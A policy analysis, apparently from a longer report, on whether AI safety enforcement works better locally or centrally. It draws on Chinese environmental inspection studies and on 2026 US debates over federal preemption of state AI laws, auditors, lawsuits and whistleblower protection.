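Blind tests would also reach only some AI systems. Testers can buy access to a public chatbot, but not to a model that a company uses only internally or to an unfinished research project. Officials would therefore have a strong reason to check public products and little reason to check the other systems, which include many of the projects that China's provinces are supposed to send for expert review. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter companies and test those systems on site.

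Safety scores also depend on luck. Suppose 10% of the systems in every province are unsafe and the central government tests 20 in each. About one province in eight would pass with no failures, and about one in eight would have at least four, twice the expected number. Officials in the first group would be promoted and those in the second punished, even though their provinces are equally safe. Testing 200 systems in each province would remove most of this luck, but would take some 6,000 tests a year across about thirty provinces. Deducting the same number of points for each failure, instead of setting a ceiling on failures, would also help, because officials just above a ceiling can save their careers by hiding one case, and those far above it have little reason to improve.

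China does not yet seem ready for testing on that scale. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes an official at the national internet regulator's technical centre as saying that routine expert testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards still needs to be built up. The new national framework combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Only the spot checks could serve as blind tests, and only if the regulators doing them do not work for the province being scored.

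In September 2026 Beijing's city government announced plans for its own AI safety test range and a set of testing tools, Sina Finance reported. The range could help the city find faults that its officials would otherwise miss. But if the central government used the results to score the city, Beijing's officials would control the tests used to judge their own work, as local officials controlled the air monitors before China automated them.

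The EU cannot promote or demote the head of a national authority, and American governors answer to voters. The nearest equivalent in the EU and the US would be to publish comparable test results for each country or state. A bad result would then hurt an official's career only if voters or ministers cared about it, and a minister trying to attract AI companies might not.

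## Does it help to move enforcement to a higher level of government?

A safety score leaves local leaders in charge of the inspectors. In May 2010 the government of Guzhen, a county in eastern China, removed six environmental officials, including their bureau's head, after they had inspected a rubber factory three times in 20 days. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Organizing regulatory structure and local air quality* that the county considered the inspections bad for investment. If a higher level of government had employed the officials, the county could not have removed them.

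### A new employer for the inspectors

In September 2016, China's central government announced that control of county environmental bureaus would move up to the city level, a change called vertical management. Before the change, the city's environmental bureau gave each county bureau professional guidance, but the county government funded the county bureau and chose its leaders. Under vertical management, county bureaus became branches of the city bureau, which took over their tasks, budgets and appointments.

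Counties switched at different times, so Li and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that had not. They dated each switch by the day the county bureau put up its new sign. In counties that had switched, the Air Quality Index (higher means dirtier air) had fallen by 8.6% relative to the other counties after 14 weeks, and by 25.1% after 24 weeks. *Cutting ties with local bureaucrats*, which also used the timing of the reform in each county, found that individual firms polluted less.

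The reform seems to have made officials more willing to act rather than better equipped. County bureaus became more likely to impose penalties. Cities that had begun the reform by 2018 did not investigate more, but their air pollution cases started to reduce emissions, which earlier cases had not done. Li and colleagues also examined conditions that make collusion easier, such as social networks, earlier corruption and firms' political connections, and concluded that local interests had lost influence over the bureaus. Still, 24 weeks is a short time, and a new arrangement may become less effective as it ages.

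The city bureau is still part of a city government that wants growth. Xu, Li and Chen (2024), using monthly data from 2014 to 2020, found that vertical management reduced data manipulation by public bodies, but that economic growth targets weakened this effect. A city probably cares less than a county about one rubber factory, but it may care more about a company that employs thousands of people. Vertical management is therefore likely to work best on small firms.

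Provinces already organise most of China's second ethics reviews for AI, so the next level up would be a ministry in Beijing. If that were the industry ministry, which also promotes AI companies, the reviewers would work for a body with the same conflict of interest as the provinces.

Local governments also kept their interest in growth. After the reform, fewer polluting firms and more non-polluting firms registered. A province that lost control of AI reviews could likewise recruit companies whose products need no review.

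### What distance costs

Vertical management reduced pollution less in counties far from the city government and in counties where few people had internet access. Li and colleagues infer that distance makes supervision harder, and suggest that information technology can partly make up for a city bureau knowing less about local conditions than a county bureau does.

Some of the problems were mundane. In Hebei province, county officials needed the city bureau's stamp on every enforcement notice, and some spent at least a day a week travelling to get it. Many did not meet the city's higher hiring standards, so the county kept paying them even though they now worked for the city. Most could no longer be promoted to other county departments. One official in Zhejiang complained that the environmental bureau used to sit in the front row at county meetings and now sat in the third, with the state-owned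 companies. This loss of standing may make it harder for inspectors to get help from the local police or planning office.

China has also reversed reforms of this kind. In 1998 it created a national drug regulator and gave each province control over the drug inspectors in its cities and counties, to make the inspectors independent. By 2008 food and drug regulation was back under local administration.

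AI reviewers can read a project plan from anywhere, so distance should matter less for them than for factory inspectors. Distance will matter more when the AI runs a local hospital or chemical plant and someone has to observe in person how the staff use it.

### Inspectors who come for a month

Beijing can also leave local inspectors in place and occasionally send its own. In 2016 and 2017, central teams visited cities in rotation for a month at a time. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) tracked sulphur dioxide readings at coal power plants before, during and after the visits. Concentrations fell by 25–27% during the visits, then returned to their old level within about two months. The plants achieved part of the reduction by generating less electricity, and they generated more than usual after the inspectors left.

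After inspections in China, pollution returned sooner at state-owned plants that answered to the central government than at those that answered to the city. This is the opposite of what we would expect if central oversight were stricter. One possible reason is that city officials, having just been through an inspection, kept up the pressure on their own plants but had less power over those that answered to the central government. Karplus and Wu (2021) also found that letting citizens file complaints during the inspections did not make the improvement last.

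Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reported more favourable results in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China*. The first round of inspections reduced air pollution in the inspected provinces, and the improvement lasted, mainly for sulphur dioxide and PM10. The two results may be compatible, because Feng and colleagues measured air pollution across whole cities. Inspectors could have closed small workshops permanently while the power plants waited for the inspectors to leave. *An evolutionary game study on the collaborative governance of environmental pollution*, which reviews this research, treats whether the effect lasts as an open question and reports that inspections do little to change local governments' incentives.

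An AI company could wait out an inspection more easily than a power plant could, because it could turn on stricter filters for a month and then turn them off with a few commands. Central inspectors would therefore do better to demand changes that are hard to undo, such as redesigning a control system so that a person can stop it.

### When Beijing makes the policies

Since 2013 China has also moved policymaking towards Beijing, and in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) estimate the harm this did. They searched 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports, identified 115,679 distinct policies from 2004 to 2020, and traced where each began and who copied it. Over that period, 82% of the policies that local governments adopted had started locally. After 2013, the share that came from the central government rose by 40%, and officials improved their chances of promotion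 by carrying out Beijing's policies rather than by inventing their own, as they had before.

Luo and colleagues measured how well a policy suited a place, concentrating on policies that promote a particular industry. The first measure divides the industry's share of past investment in a city by its share nationally. If car making received 6% of a city's investment over the previous decade and 3% of the country's, the city scores 2 for cars. The second measure applies the same idea to the industries that supply car makers. Both use data from before the policy began, so the policy cannot have raised the score.

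Industrial policies from Beijing fitted local conditions 18–22% worse than policies made locally. For example, wind farms did well in the windy north-west, but after 2013 central directives spread them to provinces such as Hunan and Hubei, which had too little wind and too few power lines. Poor fit also made policies less effective. When a city's investment score was one standard deviation higher, a policy led to 29% more industrial output, while the difference was 8% with the supply measure.

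Centralisation also had a benefit. Before 2013, city leaders competing for the same posts avoided copying each other's successful policies, which would have made a rival look good. Afterwards this distortion disappeared. Luo and colleagues' rough calculation, based on the investment measure, compares the two effects:

| Per year | Loss from worse fit | Gain from less rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 580 billion yuan | 121 billion yuan |
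| Exports | 437 billion yuan | 91 billion yuan |
| Patent filings | 10,486 | 2,194 |

The losses are almost five times the gains. But this is a study of industrial policy, not safety enforcement. It measures output, exports and patents, so a policy that prevented deaths but reduced output somewhat would look like a failure. It also covers who makes policies, not who inspects firms. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that centralisation may serve other purposes. They found that Beijing was more likely than local governments to promote industries related to national security.

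Adapting enforcement to local conditions probably matters less for AI models, which can do harm anywhere, than for wind farms. It matters more for products that have to work in a particular place, such as driverless cars.

The loss of local experiments is more relevant to AI. Nobody yet knows the best way to review an AI system, and provincial officials who gain nothing from trying a new method probably won't look for one. This loss is hard to measure because, as Luo and colleagues point out, they can only study written policies. On the other hand, officials who win promotion by following Beijing have a reason to enforce a central safety rule if it does not conflict with Beijing's plans for the AI industry.

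### The centre may want growth too

Within a country, moving enforcement to the national level deals with two of the four mechanisms, because a national government counts harm in every province and a company cannot play one province off against another. But national governments also compete with each other for AI companies, and a national official can be as eager for growth as a mayor.

The US federal government has been both more lenient and stricter than the states. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the department later asked to join xAI's case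 against Colorado, and the state's legislature then repealed most of its AI law.

The administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that Anthropic could in practice comply only by withdrawing the model from the public. *Lawfare* reported in October 2026 that the model was available again from 1 July.

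No state could have used export controls, so federal enforcement can be more powerful. Bullock objects that the government had to improvise with legal powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. The administration went from fighting state safety laws to itself blocking a model in only six months, which suggests that its strictness depends on events and could fade as quickly. Bullock also doubts that the Commerce Department, which would run most of the proposed federal systems, prioritises AI safety, because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of such concerns.

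Companies also lobby national governments. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the main bill in Congress and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. If federal law overrides state law, a company has to persuade only Congress instead of many states.

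### One national rule or many state rules

Congress spent the second half of 2026 discussing what should happen to state laws:

| Proposal | What the federal government would do | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft, June | Require published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Much the same, with stricter duties for the largest developers | Overrides fewer |
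| Senate draft, September | Impose a duty of care and block unsafe models | Overrides them |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Have outside bodies evaluate models, and block dangerous ones, but set no binding safety standards | Stronger laws stay |
| MONITOR Act, December | Approve each advanced model before release | Stronger laws stay |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, December | Put government evaluators inside companies and set safety standards | Stronger laws stay |

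Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft, and Capitol Releases explains that its sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers the September negotiations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the last three bills and calls their treatment of state laws a remarkable political shift. None of the bills is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

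Supporters of a single rule mainly point to the cost of complying with many. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July bill's sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules and give developers clear requirements. But the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that complying with all three should cost little more than complying with the strictest. The cost would be much higher if states' rules contradicted each other. State laws on particular uses of AI vary more, but American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the June draft largely left those laws in place.

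Spillovers are a better argument for national enforcement, because a national government is accountable for the harm and costs that one state's decisions cause in other states.

Bullock's main argument is about capacity. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who will therefore compete to cause the least trouble. The state's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules against this. The June draft would have given a federal centre $100 million a year and the power to license auditors, revoke licences and set rules on conflicts of interest. California's law has a related problem, since xAI can comply by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms. In both states the rules are too weak to require more, so neither example shows a state being lenient with a local company.

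Bullock nevertheless called the June draft worse than no law because it would have overridden too much state law. It covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No earlier preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody can predict how courts would read it. Bullock would accept federal rules that replaced only the state laws they matched.

Timing is another reason to keep the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that Congress can cancel state laws at once, but federal evaluation methods and certified assessors will take years to develop. In the meantime, there might be no working rules. In September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for a strong federal minimum that states could add to.

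States also try out ideas that the federal government can copy. Bullock notes that parts of the June draft repeated California's SB 53 almost word for word. If Congress had imposed its ten-year moratorium in 2025, SB 53 would probably not have existed.

### Between local and central enforcement

Governments can also combine the two levels, or give power to people outside both. Each arrangement deals with some of the reasons for lax enforcement and leaves others:

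| Arrangement | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Central minimum with local additions | Spillovers and competition, in the text of the rules | Both, in how strictly officials enforce them; the multitask problem; collusion |
| Central body that can take over a stalled case | Spillovers and competition, in cases it knows about | The multitask problem, where nobody opens a case; collusion |
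| Several enforcers with overlapping powers | Competition and collusion; spillovers, if the enforcers are in different places | The multitask problem |
| Private lawsuits | All four, once somebody can prove harm | All four, while the harm is hidden or hard to trace |
| Whistleblower protection | Collusion; part of the multitask problem | Spillovers and competition |

A central minimum stops states from competing by writing weaker rules, but if the states enforce that minimum, they can still compete by enforcing it laxly. The December bills avoid this by creating a federal regulator in the Commerce Department, so enforcement would not depend on the states' willingness.

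A takeover power suits cases like the Irish investigation of Google, where the regulator was visibly slow. The European Commission has such a power over the largest online platforms, while its AI Office is in charge of general-purpose AI models from the start. A takeover power is less useful when a local official never opens a case, because outsiders can't tell whether the official ignored a violation or the company obeyed the rules. Local officials might also leave every unpopular case to the centre. Fixed deadlines, like those the EU has adopted for data protection cases, would let the centre step in when a deadline is missed, without having to prove bad faith.

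Overlapping powers make collusion harder because a company has to win over every enforcer. California learned what a Cruise taxi had done to a pedestrian only because a second agency had the information. But each enforcer may assume that another is doing the work. Suppose a single agency has a 40% chance of finding a dangerous fault. Three agencies that search independently and just as hard have a combined chance of 78%. If each relies on the others and its own chance drops to 15%, their combined chance is only 39%, slightly worse than the single agency's. Giving each enforcer a list of systems that it must check would reduce this problem, though it would create some duplicated work for companies.

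Private lawsuits do not depend on an official's time, ambitions or friendships. A victim can sue even if the developer is the largest employer in another state. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which might have allowed Hugging Face to sue OpenAI under the Act. By contrast, EPIC points out that only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new AI law, so a rejected job applicant cannot sue under it even if the attorney general does nothing.

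Courts usually act after the damage, and victims can sue only if they know who caused it. Someone who never learns that software rejected their application will not sue. A developer may also find it cheaper to pay occasional damages than to fix a model, and a small company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company and an official have agreed to hide, and they save inspectors time by showing them where to look. But if the official already knows about the danger and ignores it because the harm falls elsewhere or the company might leave, a report has to reach someone else to make a difference.

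Bullock explains that the June draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, whom California already protects. A separate proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger that breaks no law, which matters because much risky AI development is legal. Employees also need an authority other than the local one to report to. According to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the July bill gave them no way to report violations of its own rules.
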